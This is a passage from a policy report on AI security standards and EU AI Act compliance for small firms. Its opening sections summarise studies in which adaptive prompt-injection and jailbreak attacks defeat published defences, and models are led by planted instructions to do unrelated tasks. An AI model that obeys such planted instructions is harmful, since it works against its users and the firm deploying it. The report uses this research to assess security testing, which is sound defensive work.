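In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models, some against prompt injection and others against users who try to get forbidden answers. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, more than 90% succeeded against most of them. One defence that had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks let through 96% of the adapted ones. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of cases, one of the automated attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants between them succeeded every time.

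These attackers had advantages that a petty criminal may lack. The researchers put no tight limit on computing power, and when they tested programs that screen text for attacks, they let the attacker see the program's confidence score. The success rates therefore don't predict how often a small firm will be broken into, but they do show that the original tests were a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

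A later comparison found a smaller drop. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences on a small open model. The most successful attack against each defence worked, on average, 21.7% of the time for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive ones only 40, which the researchers had picked as vulnerable. Their own defence kept the success rate of every adaptive attack they tried below 10%. That is encouraging, but the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well in their inventors' tests.

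Safeguards outside the model have a better record so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attempts by an adaptive AI attacker to make a model reveal secrets, across nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter probably works best when the firm knows exactly what must not be revealed, such as a password. It is harder to write one that recognises every confidential remark in a client's file.

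There is less evidence on safeguards that check an assistant's actions, such as payments or deletions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a method for testing them, on the grounds that nobody knew whether they would stop a strong attacker who adapts to them. These results give small firms another reason to prioritize narrow permissions.

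### How much a clean result proves

If a firm sends *n* test attacks and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero, because the attacks may have failed by chance. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result. Unless *n* is very small, that rate is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

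Statisticians call this a 95% confidence limit. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean result would occur less than one time in twenty. The last column of the table applies that rate to 100 separate attempts.

| Test attacks, none successful | True success rate could still be | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20% | Almost certain |
| 30 | 10% | Almost certain |
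| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The bicycle shop keeps about thirty test messages, perhaps fifteen of them attacks. If all fifteen attacks fail, the shop can rule out a success rate much above 20%, but that isn't enough to tell customers that the assistant is secure. The shop can still use the messages to notice when a new version of the model behaves worse.

Even the 3/*n* limit is optimistic, because the calculation treats the test attacks as a random sample of the attacks that the system will face. Real attackers choose whatever seems most likely to work and learn from each failure. The calculation also assumes that the test attacks are independent of each other, so fifteen rewordings of one idea are much weaker evidence than fifteen different ideas.

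An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how far off the limit can be. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built 100 scenarios in which a model worked on a user's task and came across planted instructions to do something unrelated. AI attackers had up to 150 attempts at each scenario. Google's Gemini 4 Argon model resisted three weaker attackers in all 100 scenarios, so the 3/*n* rule would suggest that at most about 3% were vulnerable. A stronger attacker succeeded in 13 scenarios with the same number of attempts, and in 34 with up to 320.

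The researchers had switched off Google's safeguards outside the model. The planted instructions were also mostly harmless, so a model might resist a plainly damaging request more often. But the model was the same throughout, and the result changed because the attacker improved. A test that a firm passed last year may therefore overstate its security today, even if its system has not changed.

The experiment also included three open-weight models, the kind a firm can download. They resisted the strongest attacker in no more than 5 of the 100 scenarios after 150 attempts.

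A system can also pass a test because the attack did not work properly. *RAISED* (2026) tests a defence against prompt injection with an adaptive attack tool, which made no progress in most set-ups. The paper does not report this as a success, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". A firm that pays for a test should expect an equally candid report, which includes how long the tester worked, what the tester knew about the system, how many attempts failed and whether the tester changed approach.

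### Deciding what counts as a pass

Neither European text sets a pass mark, so a firm has to set its own. It should do this before the test, because almost any result looks acceptable to someone who wants to launch soon.

The most informative test for the bicycle shop bypasses the model and checks the code that looks up orders. The web developer assumes that an attacker has taken full control of the assistant, and sends that code the requests the assistant could then make. Every request for another customer's order has to fail. Ordinary code always returns the same result for the same request, so a few dozen well-chosen requests can check this rule far more reliably than thousands of chat messages can check a model.

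The shop can then set a different standard for the chat window. It would stop the launch if any test message exposed another customer's data, but if a message only made the assistant say something silly, it would add that to a list of faults to fix. A tester who spends a day trying new approaches may well get the assistant to ignore its instructions. The shop could accept that as long as the assistant reveals nothing beyond the one order the customer is entitled to see.

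When a test attack succeeds, the developer should add the message to the collection of test attacks and fix the cause. Passing the same test again proves little, since the developer wrote the fix with that message in mind. It helps to keep back a few attacks that the developer has never seen and use them to test the fix.

The software company cannot separate the model from its safeguards as easily, because the ranking itself is the product. It can use its limit of five places for a false certificate as the pass mark, but it should test several sizes of attack, because a result for 300 false applications does not show what 1,000 would do.

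### Ways to show that the firm followed the rules

A firm can make its own declaration, pay an outsider to check, or do what the AI Act requires for its type of system.

| Route | Who checks | What the result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration to EN 304 223 | The firm | The firm states that it meets the requirements | Whether anyone else would agree |
| Outside audit against EN 304 223 | An auditor chosen by the firm or its customer | An outsider has examined the evidence | How strict the auditor was |
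| Certificate for a management system, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | The firm has working procedures | Whether a particular system resists attack |
| Internal control under the AI Act | The provider | The provider takes legal responsibility for a high-risk system | Whether an authority would accept its evidence |
| Outside assessment under the AI Act | A body that a national authority has approved for the task | An independent body accepts that the system meets the Act | Attacks that the assessment did not consider |

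A self-declaration is enough for most small firms unless a customer asks for more, but a single sentence on a website is worth little. A useful declaration gives the date, the edition of the standard and the exact system, lists any provisions that do not apply and why, and offers the test record on request. The statement about withstanding adversarial attacks is the hardest to write honestly. The firm could describe what it tested and what damage remains possible, and let the customer decide whether that is good enough.

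The software company assesses its own product, even though the product is classed as "high-risk". Article 43 of the AI Act sets this route for systems used in employment, education and most other areas listed in Annex III. The company has to check that its quality management system meets the Act, examine its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirm that the way it designed and monitors the system matches that documentation. It then signs the EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. No outside body has to approve the documentation first, though an authority can ask for it later.

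Biometric systems are the exception in Annex III. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Where these are missing, an outside body must do the assessment, so a further delay to the standards could deprive a small biometrics firm of the option to assess itself, as well as of legal certainty. AI in regulated products such as medical devices generally goes through the assessment that the product law already requires.

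Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues criticise that last arrangement in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026). They argue that by borrowing procedures from product laws, the Act classifies risks in a way that neglects those specific to AI. They also doubt that several of the procedures suit AI systems. All four work for Germany's accreditation body, which approves the organisations that carry out assessments. They know the procedures well, but their employer has a stake in how much outside assessment the law requires.

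Retraining may require the software company to repeat its conformity assessment, because the Act requires a new one after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider planned in advance and described in its original documentation. The company should therefore describe its quarterly retraining in that documentation, including the tests each new model must pass. Otherwise it may have to argue every quarter that the latest model is not a substantial modification.

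### The missing method for EN 304 223

An auditor checking a firm against EN 304 223 needs to know what evidence is enough for each provision. ETSI plans to address this in TS 104 216, a specification for conformity assessment. A British government notice from January 2026, carried by Wired-Gov, described it as still in development. An ETSI article on EN 304 223 published in May mentioned the practical guide and the mapping to the AI Act but not TS 104 216.

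Without a common method, one auditor may accept a two-page incident plan while another asks for minutes of a rehearsal. A small firm that needs an audit now should agree with the customer beforehand on what the auditor will check for each provision. This agreement would also protect the firm if the finished specification is stricter, since the customer would have little reason to object to checks it had approved.

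### Continuous auditing

ETSI has finished a different specification, TS 104 008, on keeping an assessment up to date. It covers quality, safety, transparency and governance as well as security. When publishing it, ETSI (2026) argued that "point-in-time audits are no longer sufficient" for systems that change through updates, retraining and new data.

In an ordinary audit, a person reads documents and interviews staff over a few days, then writes a report. Under ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), most of this work becomes automatic:

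1. The firm lists the requirements that apply to the system.
2. It turns each one into something a program can measure, with a threshold.
3. Software collects evidence such as logs and test results, either on a schedule or after an event such as a model update.
4. It compares the evidence with the thresholds and reports any failures.
5. The firm corrects the fault, and the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked.

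The software company could have a program repeat the poisoning test after every retraining and raise an alarm if holders of the false certificate rose more than five places. The company could review the reports itself or let an outside assessor review them. ETSI also describes a "living certificate", which a certification body could renew or withdraw automatically as new evidence arrives.

The method suits AI because a yearly audit would examine only one of the firm's four models. But it does not make the threshold easier to choose, and it will miss an attack that nobody thought to measure. A long run of passing results could even make the firm less likely to look for such attacks.

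Before a firm can use the method, ETSI also requires it to have a thorough knowledge of the applicable standards and laws, expertise in both AI and auditing, reliable equipment for continuous monitoring, an AI training programme for relevant staff, and a named person responsible for the risks of each system. A company with six programmers and no security specialist would struggle to meet all of these conditions.

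Whether automation saves work depends mainly on how often the system changes. Suppose a manual round of tests and records takes the company 15 hours, while an automated one takes 120 hours to build and 2 hours to review each time. Automation would start saving time at the tenth round, which would come after two and a half years if the company retrained the system every three months, or after ten weeks if it retrained every week. This calculation leaves out repairs to the monitoring software.

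Continuous auditing would therefore add work for most small providers at first, and for those with stable systems it might never be worth the effort. ETSI acknowledges that the AI Act does not explicitly require it. Without adopting the whole specification, the software company can get the most useful part by writing a script that runs its main tests after each retraining and saves the dated results. A shared service could make continuous auditing worthwhile for more small providers, for example if the maker of a popular retraining tool built the measurements into its product.

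### Whether compliance reduces harm

This effort is worthwhile only if following a standard reduces the harm that firms suffer or cause. The best-known evidence comes from conventional cybersecurity, where the British government reports that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims than those without.

Firms choose whether to seek the certificate, and those that do may already be more careful and so make fewer claims anyway. The 92% figure therefore does not show that the controls prevented 92% of incidents. Suppose that 1% of careful firms and 10% of careless ones make a claim each year, and that the certificate has no effect. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 30% of the others are, 1.9% of certified firms and 7.3% of the others will make a claim. Certified firms would then make 74% fewer claims than the others.

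In the same simple model, selection could explain the whole 92% only if careless firms made claims at more than twelve times the rate of careful ones and the certificate separated the two groups almost perfectly. The scheme's controls, such as prompt updates and limited access rights, also block attacks that security specialists understand well. The controls therefore probably account for some of the difference, but the claims figure alone cannot show how much.

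A better comparison would use firms that became certified because a customer insisted. These firms are less likely to have been unusually careful beforehand, and a growing number of large businesses make this demand. An insurer could compare the certified firms' claims before and after certification with those of similar firms whose customers did not require it.

No comparable evidence appears to exist for AI security standards. ETSI gives no figures on incidents among firms that follow EN 304 223. The standard is a year old, and the firms that follow it are hard to count because there is no agreed assessment method. Attacks on AI are also hard to count, since a firm may never discover that a hidden instruction caused a leak.

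Insurance claims would miss part of the harm, because job applicants passed over by a poisoned model have no policy to claim on.

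## How requirements could be scaled for small firms

Much of the cost of following a standard doesn't depend on the size of the firm. A firm of 10 pays as much for a copy of the standard as a firm of 250 and takes about as long to write an incident plan for a similar system, so it spends about 25 times as much per employee on these. This difference matters less for the ETSI baseline than for the requirements on high-risk systems, where some published estimates put the cost of compliance at hundreds of thousands of euros.

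### What the documents and the work cost

ETSI's standard is free, but national standards bodies sell the CEN-CENELEC texts. DIN (2026) charges from €149.80 for the draft prEN 18282, and a firm that buys it now may have to pay again for the final version. Bertelsmann Stiftung's study *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (November 2025) gives a typical price of €100 to €300 per standard. A provider may have to buy several just to find out which ones apply.

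The finished standards may become free to read. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards which give a presumption of conformity are part of EU law and that people must be able to read them at no cost. ISO and IEC sued the Commission that December to protect their copyright. The ruling does not apply to a draft like prEN 18282, which the Commission has not cited.

Price is one of four obstacles that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a network of small technology firms, identified in a position paper. According to StandICT.eu's *The EU Cybersecurity Act and the role of standards for SMEs*, the others were standards that don't suit different kinds of firm, low awareness, and poor access to the bodies that write standards.

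Staff time costs more than documents, but there is little data on it. During the consultation on the British code that became EN 304 223, 65 organisations answered a question about financial implications. According to the UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), 62% expected some and 15% expected none, but very few gave figures. The earlier estimate of 105 hours for the bicycle shop therefore can't be checked against survey data. At an assumed €40 an hour, those hours would cost €4,200, and three days of outside testing at €1,000 a day would bring the total to €7,200.

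For high-risk systems, the highest published estimate of compliance cost is at least 40 times the lowest. The lowest comes from the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues did the research behind the Commission's impact assessment in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*.

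Much of the disagreement concerns the quality management system, the procedures a provider uses to control how it designs, tests and corrects its products. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that the policy analyst Ben Mueller included it in a higher estimate because it costs hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already had one, so counting it would be "misleading". That assumption is least convincing for small firms, which often have no written procedures.

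DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), a letter from technology and manufacturing lobbies, attributes a much higher estimate to the Commission's analysis, of up to €319,000 at first and up to €150,000 a year afterwards for an SME with one high-risk system. It also cites a 2025 study, published by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, that reached €600,000. That study added a compliance employee at about €100,000 a year, outside certification at more than €200,000, and 10–20% of managers' time. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, puts the cost to SMEs of complying through harmonised standards at about €200,000 a year or more.

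| Estimate | What it counts | Total | Per employee, 10 staff | Per employee, 250 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft prEN 18282 | One copy from DIN | €150 | €15 | €0.60 |
| ETSI baseline (illustration) | 105 hours of work and three days of outside testing | €7,200 | €720 | €29 |
| Commission's 2021 proposal | Requirements and verification for one high-risk system, without a quality management system | €9,000–14,500 | €900–1,450 | €36–58 |
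| Commission analysis, as cited by DIGITALEUROPE | Initial compliance for one high-risk system | Up to €319,000 | €31,900 | €1,276 |
| The same, each later year | Continuing compliance | Up to €150,000 | €15,000 | €600 |
| 2025 study cited by DIGITALEUROPE | Initial compliance, with certification and staff | €600,000 | €60,000 | €2,400 |

The last two columns assume that both firms have one system. A firm of 250 may well have several, which would narrow the gap.

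Except for the first two rows, these figures cover the whole AI Act, including data quality and human oversight, so cybersecurity accounts for only part of them. The €600,000 also includes certification that many providers don't need. The company whose software ranks job applicants may assess its own product, so the law doesn't require it to spend €200,000 on an outside assessor.

Claims about lost profit need similar care. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, warned that compliance could cut an SME's profits by 40%. He assumed that the average SME has a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%, which implies a cost of about €400,000. But €10 million is the highest turnover the EU allows for a "small" enterprise, and most SMEs are far below it. A firm of ten with a turnover of €1 million and the same margin earns €100,000, so a bill of €319,000 would take more than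 three years' profit. The effect on a firm that small depends largely on whether it has to pay the full amount.

Intellera Consulting (2022) worked with a panel of European SMEs that provide AI to estimate costs for a standard SME provider under four scenarios, the first adapted from the official cost model. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *The AI Act* presents the research as a more realistic estimate that also shows how SMEs can spread the costs.

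The UK government argued that the impact of a successful attack outweighs the cost of good security. This comparison leaves out how likely an attack is. If the baseline costs €7,200 and an attack would cost the firm €72,000, the work pays for itself in the first year only if it lowers the chance of an attack by at least ten percentage points. In later years, when the firm needs about 45 hours of work and no outside tester, a reduction of 2.5 points would be enough.

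A firm that makes this calculation for itself will also ignore losses that fall on other people. When a supplier leaks hospital records, the patients bear much of the harm. This is the main argument for imposing requirements from outside, but it doesn't settle how demanding they should be for a small firm.

### One minimum for everyone

The UK government's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* proposed baseline requirements for the whole AI supply chain. One reason to include small firms is that attackers look for the weakest company in a chain, which may be the smallest. A single minimum also gives buyers one set of requirements to ask for, and means a growing firm doesn't have to start again under stricter ones.

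The British government also lowered its minimum requirements before they reached ETSI. After the consultation, it removed fixed time periods for staff training and cut back detailed rules on security testing, which some respondents had found too prescriptive. It made a few provisions stricter, including the one on giving users guidance. Of the 116 respondents who answered, 80% supported the plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, though this does not necessarily mean they supported one level of requirements for every firm.

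In the main reply, *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024), the trade association techUK reported that most members who contributed saw no need for a new national code and wanted the government to cover AI risks in existing standards. They feared that overlapping codes would cause confusion, which techUK considered especially serious for SMEs.

This objection is strongest for a firm that already follows ISO/IEC 27001. The bicycle shop follows no standard, so it has nothing to duplicate. Its difficulty is that the same minimum of 49 requirements applies whether its assistant can read the whole order database or just the opening hours, with only a little room to take cost into account.

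### Duties that follow the risk

*Digital Omnibus*, from the EESC, an EU advisory body that represents employers, workers and other groups, favours obligations tailored to actual risk. Bertelsmann Stiftung argues that firm size should not decide them, because a badly designed hiring tool is "no less discriminatory simply because its provider employs fewer than 250 people". The same applies to security, since a stolen medical record does as much damage whether the company that held it has three employees or three thousand.

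Scaling requirements by risk also saves effort where little can go wrong, but somebody has to judge the risk, and simple criteria can mislead. For example, the EESC suggests simpler rules for AI used inside a company, because the AI Act mostly addresses risks from services for consumers and the public. But internal uses can be among the most dangerous for security. The ReLeak attacks worked because an internal assistant could read an employee's email and documents.

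Small firms also object that a duty can match the risk and still be too much for them. Small Business Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) welcomed harmonised rules but warned that the Commission's proposal, which already sorted systems by risk, would overburden SMEs. The organisation represents SMEs in standardisation, so it has a clear interest, but its point is hard to dismiss because a small provider of a high-risk system must carry out the full list of duties with the staff it already has.

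Bertelsmann Stiftung proposes keeping the duties and funding more help, such as free consultations with regulators, shared testing tools and vouchers for conformity assessments. This is a good approach as long as the help is available before the duties take effect.

### Lighter duties for small firms

The German AI Association (2026) says the way the EU has implemented the AI Act has placed disproportionate burdens on start-ups, SMEs and slightly larger companies. The *Digital Omnibus Position Paper* (2026) from ACT, a trade group for app developers, calls for compliance that is "workable, predictable, and proportionate", including lighter documentation.

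If a small firm cannot afford the full list of requirements, it may ignore them or leave the market to larger competitors. A shorter list that the firm follows would then protect customers better. Headcount is also easy to check, so a firm can tell at once which rules apply without hiring a consultant.

Headcount is a poor guide to the damage a firm can cause, particularly in software, where three people can serve several hospitals. Exempting firms below a headcount limit also gives those just under it a reason not to hire. The exemption may not help small firms much, because a cautious hospital would probably write the waived requirements into its contract.

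Organisations that speak for small firms do not necessarily want them exempted from security requirements. In *Cyber Resilience Act* (2023), the association Small Business Standards welcomed stronger security throughout the supply chain and raised the cost to SMEs as a separate problem. A government could accept both points by keeping the requirements and making them cheaper to meet.

### Duties for the large suppliers

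According to techUK, industry agrees that responsibility should move away from end-users as far as possible when they deploy a ready-trained system as its developer intended. In its response to the same consultation, summarised in its *AI security*, the accountants' association ACCA highlighted the risks to end-users in small and medium-sized firms.

Fixing a weakness at the supplier can take far less work overall than leaving each customer to deal with it. If a supplier spends 1,000 hours on a fix for 100,000 small customers, that comes to 36 seconds per customer. If each customer spent an hour on a workaround instead, the total would be 100,000 hours, and many would get it wrong. Customers cannot repair some faults themselves. For example, only Microsoft could repair the ReLeak flaws.

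But a supplier cannot decide who should see a customer's files. In the bicycle shop's case, the supplier was responsible for only 6 of the 72 provisions in EN 304 223. Stricter duties could raise that number, for example by making test results and notice of model changes compulsory, but the shop would still be responsible for the database account. The phrase "as intended" also lets suppliers avoid responsibility, because they write the terms that define the intended use.

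Heavy duties on suppliers may also reduce competition. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Digital Omnibus* argues that simpler rules alone will not make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. Heavy duties could increase that dependence if only the largest foreign companies can afford to meet them. Many small firms are suppliers themselves, so the duties would need a size limit to avoid burdening the firms they were meant to help.

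### The four approaches in two cases

Suppose a three-person company sells two hospitals a tool that summarises referral letters. The company uses a hosted model and keeps letters about 90,000 patients on its own server. Now suppose a forty-person shop uses a hosted chatbot to write marketing text. The shop has connected nothing to the chatbot, and staff enter only public product details.

| Approach | Hospital tool, 3 staff | Marketing text, 40 staff |
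|---|---|---|
| One minimum for everyone | A useful start, but probably too little for this data | Far more work than the use justifies |
| Duties that follow the risk | Strict duties that three people may be unable to carry out alone | Little beyond rules on what staff may enter |
| Lighter duties for small firms | The most relief where an attack would do the most harm | Relief from duties it hardly needs in the first place |
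| Duties for the large suppliers | Help with the model, but not with the server or the letters | Covers nearly everything |

Lighter duties for small firms give the worst result, because the company with the medical records is the smaller of the two, so less would be required of it. A single minimum for all firms would take each of that company's three people nearly a week if the work resembled the bicycle shop's, and the hospitals would still want more than the minimum.

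Only the risk-based approach treats the two firms differently for the right reason, but the AI Act's categories would be a poor way to apply it here. They depend mainly on a system's purpose, so a tool that only summarises letters might not be high-risk unless it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment. For security, it is more useful to ask what an outsider could reach through the system and what they could make it do.

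The most sensible combination is to base the required protection on risk, adjust only the way a firm records and proves it according to size, and make suppliers responsible for whatever only they can fix. The hospital company would still need a restricted server, tested backups and an outside test, but it could describe them in ten pages instead of a hundred. It could also ask the hospitals to run the tool on their own servers. Never holding the letters would save it more work than most exemptions could, although the hospitals would take on some of that work.

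### What EU law already grants

The AI Act's relief for SMEs mostly reduces paperwork and procedures. The Digital Omnibus extended some of that relief to small mid-caps, which Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda* describes as companies with up to 750 people and a turnover of up to €150 million.

| Measure for high-risk systems | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for technical documentation | Yes | Yes, added by the Omnibus |
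| Simplified parts of the quality management system | Yes; before the Omnibus, only micro firms | No |
| Priority access to national sandboxes | Yes | No |
| Lower fees for outside conformity assessment | Yes, according to size | No |
| Lower maximum fines | Yes | Yes, except for prohibited uses of AI |
| Exemption from the cybersecurity duty in Article 15 | No | No |

The Commission has to produce the simplified documentation form, and outside assessors must accept it. The European Parliament and Council set no deadline for producing the form, so a small provider preparing for December 2027 cannot yet plan on using it. The Commission has a deadline of 2 September 2027 for a template on monitoring products after sale, which is three months before the rules apply to Annex III systems.

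Only SMEs without "partner" or "linked" enterprises can use the simplified quality management system. Under the EU's definition, a company usually has a partner if another business owns 25% or more of it, with exceptions for some investors, such as venture capital funds. A start-up part-owned by an industrial company may therefore have to set up the full system, however few people it employs.

In a sandbox, a firm develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. According to Ireland's Department of Enterprise, member states must give SMEs priority access to sandboxes and set up dedicated channels to answer their questions. The Commission must also regularly assess what certification and compliance cost SMEs. Member states have until 2 August 2027 to open national sandboxes, four months before the rules for Annex III systems apply.

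The Omnibus also lets the Commission's AI Office run a sandbox at EU level, with priority for SMEs and small mid-caps. Few of them will benefit, because the sandbox covers only systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model they are built on, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. A small firm that builds on another company's model would normally have to apply to a national sandbox.

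Maximum fines are much lower for smaller firms. For most breaches of a provider's duties, the limit is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with the higher amount applying to large companies and the lower to SMEs. An SME with a turnover of €600,000 can therefore be fined at most €18,000. The lower limit now also applies to small mid-caps, so one with a turnover of €150 million could be fined at most €4.5 million instead of €15 million. Authorities must also consider the economic viability of SMEs and small mid-caps when they set penalties.

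Bertelsmann Stiftung warns small providers of fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. Those maximums apply only to prohibited uses of AI, and the cap for an SME is the lower of the two. An order to withdraw the product could easily cost a small provider more than the fine.

The Omnibus also gives suppliers some of the work. A company that supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider what information, technical access and other help it will give. Authorities can now fine suppliers that fail to do so. Free and open-source tools, other than general-purpose models, are exempt. The requirement gives the software company a legal argument when a large supplier ignores its questions, but only for its high-risk product.

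### Relief from paperwork and relief from security

The law firm Pinsent Masons concluded from the proposal that the Omnibus would change procedures but not the core duties for high-risk systems. This proved correct for cybersecurity. Under the adopted text, a provider may fit its quality management system to its size, but it must keep "the degree of rigour and the level of protection" that compliance requires.

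One way to tell the two kinds of relief apart is to ask whether an attacker would benefit. Cutting a required form from fifty pages to five doesn't change the system an attacker faces, but letting all of a small firm's staff share one administrator password makes the system easier to attack.

Regulators can shorten the documents that people need during an attack, but should not abolish them. Without an inventory, a firm may not know which keys to replace, and without an incident plan, its staff may not know how to switch off its AI assistant. Regulators can more safely cut duplicate descriptions of the same system, formal minutes and separate reports to several authorities.

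Incident reporting is a good place to start. The president of SMEunited, an association of small businesses, supports the Commission's proposal for a single entry point for reporting cybersecurity incidents, according to EUbusiness. Simpler reporting could even improve security, because a firm of twelve that has to fill in three forms during an attack has fewer people repairing the damage.

The Omnibus did reduce one duty itself. The AI Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now only have to take measures to support AI literacy, partly because the old duty burdened smaller firms. The change applies to companies of every size, including those that could easily afford the training. It may also make some firms slightly less secure, since untrained staff may paste confidential data into a chatbot.

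The total savings are uncertain, but the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) put them at up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure covers the whole package of digital reforms, including changes to data rules, though the German AI Association took it as a sign of how heavy the AI Act's burden had become.

### Devices already in use

CEN and CENELEC's Guide 17 explains how to write standards with small firms in mind, and there is also an SME Compatibility Test for standards. Small Business Standards' *Position paper on the EU Strategy on Standardisation* asks for more promotion of both, which suggests that too few committees use them. Other measures help after a standard is finished, and most of them already exist in conventional cybersecurity.

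Cyber Essentials, the British certificate, has two tiers with the same controls. For the basic certificate, a firm answers a questionnaire and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the firm's systems. A small firm can therefore save money on assessment without lowering its protection, though a questionnaire will miss faults that the firm does not know about. EN 304 223 could use the same model and reserve outside testing for systems that hold sensitive data or can act by themselves.

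Another kind of tier describes a firm's progress. ENISA's *Where do SMEs stand in preparing for the Cyber Resilience Act?* introduces a model that small firms can use to assess their current practices and find improvements. This helps a firm decide what to do next, but a low score does not give it more time to comply with the law.

A ready-made profile saves a firm from choosing its own measures. The NIST draft by Eliot and colleagues, written for firms with no employees, includes sample scenarios for a lawyer, an online seller and a business consultant, along with worksheets for listing assets, login methods and people to call after an incident. The United States has about 28.5 million such firms. An AI version could have one profile for a practice using a chatbot that isn't connected to its other systems and another for a shop whose assistant reads orders. Each profile would need to warn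 clearly when it stops applying, for example when somebody connects a mailbox.

NIST has instead published a small-business primer to help firms understand and meet its demanding standard for protecting sensitive government information, according to its *Stronger Cybersecurity, Stronger Business* (2026). The primer makes the standard easier to read but doesn't reduce what firms have to do. A similar primer for prEN 18282 would help the software company more than the bicycle shop, which mainly needs fewer tasks.

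In consultations on the EU's data protection law, participants called for templates and checklists, especially for SMEs, according to a Commission staff paper circulated by the Council of the European Union. Germany's Federal Network Agency has run an AI service desk since July 2025, with an online compliance guide, information and free training. Bertelsmann Stiftung proposes going further with guidelines for common products, such as one on recruitment software that would list the exact documents required.

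Templates work well for facts that every firm records in the same way, such as the model's version and supplier, but badly for a threat analysis if the firm copies the sample answers. Sample answers from another shop would omit the delivery notes that the bicycle shop's assistant reads. A threat analysis template should instead have a blank space where the firm lists the text written by strangers that its system can read.

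Shared testing is also already available. The EU helps fund AI testing facilities in several sectors, including TEF-Health for health care, where small firms can get testing at reduced prices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre offers Exercise in a Box, a free online tool that lets firms rehearse their response to an attack. The hospital company could use both. A shared set of attacks would find weaknesses common to many products, but someone would still have to test the company's own connections and permissions.

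Secure defaults require the least work from small firms. Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has banned universal factory passwords on consumer devices since April 2024, so the buyer of a new camera is protected without reading any guidance. The rule began in a voluntary code. According to techUK, the government legislated because too few manufacturers followed the code, and the process took about eight years.

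A supplier could likewise ship an AI assistant with no access to email or files, no ability to send messages or make payments, and training on customers' data switched off. These settings would cost the forty-person shop nothing, and the hospital company could add only the connections it needed. Users might still turn everything on at once for convenience, so the supplier should make them approve each connection separately and show them what each one would expose.

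## How a small firm can influence a standard

Committees are more likely to write requirements that suit small firms if small firms tell them what goes wrong in practice. Few such firms can spare anyone for years of meetings, but one well-timed comment takes a day or two. For a European standard, the best time is usually the public enquiry, when anyone may comment on a complete draft.

### From proposal to citation

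The table shows how a standard moves through CEN and CENELEC, which are writing the standards for the AI Act. It draws on CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards* and an overview by Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023).

| Stage | What happens | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Anyone may propose a standard, but most proposals come through national standards bodies | Comment, if the national body invites it |
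| Drafting | Experts in a working group write the text | Join the group, or send ideas through someone in it |
| Public enquiry | National bodies collect comments and vote on the draft | Comment directly |
| Formal vote, where needed | National bodies accept or reject the final text | Try to persuade the national body |
| Publication | National bodies adopt the standard and withdraw conflicting ones | Collect problems for the next revision |
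| Citation | The Commission checks the standard and cites it in the Official Journal | Write to the Commission |

Most of a standard's text is settled during drafting, the stage that outsiders see least. Pouget and colleagues explain that the experts who draft it are not allowed to reveal working drafts or details of their discussions. CEN and CENELEC do not pay these experts. Before the enquiry, the committee also holds its own comment round, which lasts between four weeks and three months under CENELEC's *Drafting of European Standards up to Enquiry stage*.

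At the enquiry, a firm sends its comments to its national body, which prepares a national position. Countries often want opposite changes, and the working group then looks for a compromise or rejects some comments. According to Pouget and colleagues, it may also drop a disputed passage. For a small provider, this could be worse than a strict requirement, because a standard gives no presumption of conformity for matters it leaves out. A firm that objects to a passage should therefore suggest a replacement.

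CEN is shortening the process. An enquiry can now start with only the English text, and the French and German translations may arrive four weeks later. From early 2027, the committee will have six weeks after a positive enquiry to decide what happens next. If it does not reply, the standard goes to publication, so a firm that misses the enquiry may have no later chance to influence it.

If there is a formal vote, at least 71% of the weighted votes must be in favour, according to Austrian Standards' *European Standards (EN standards)*. By then the committee can make only minor edits.

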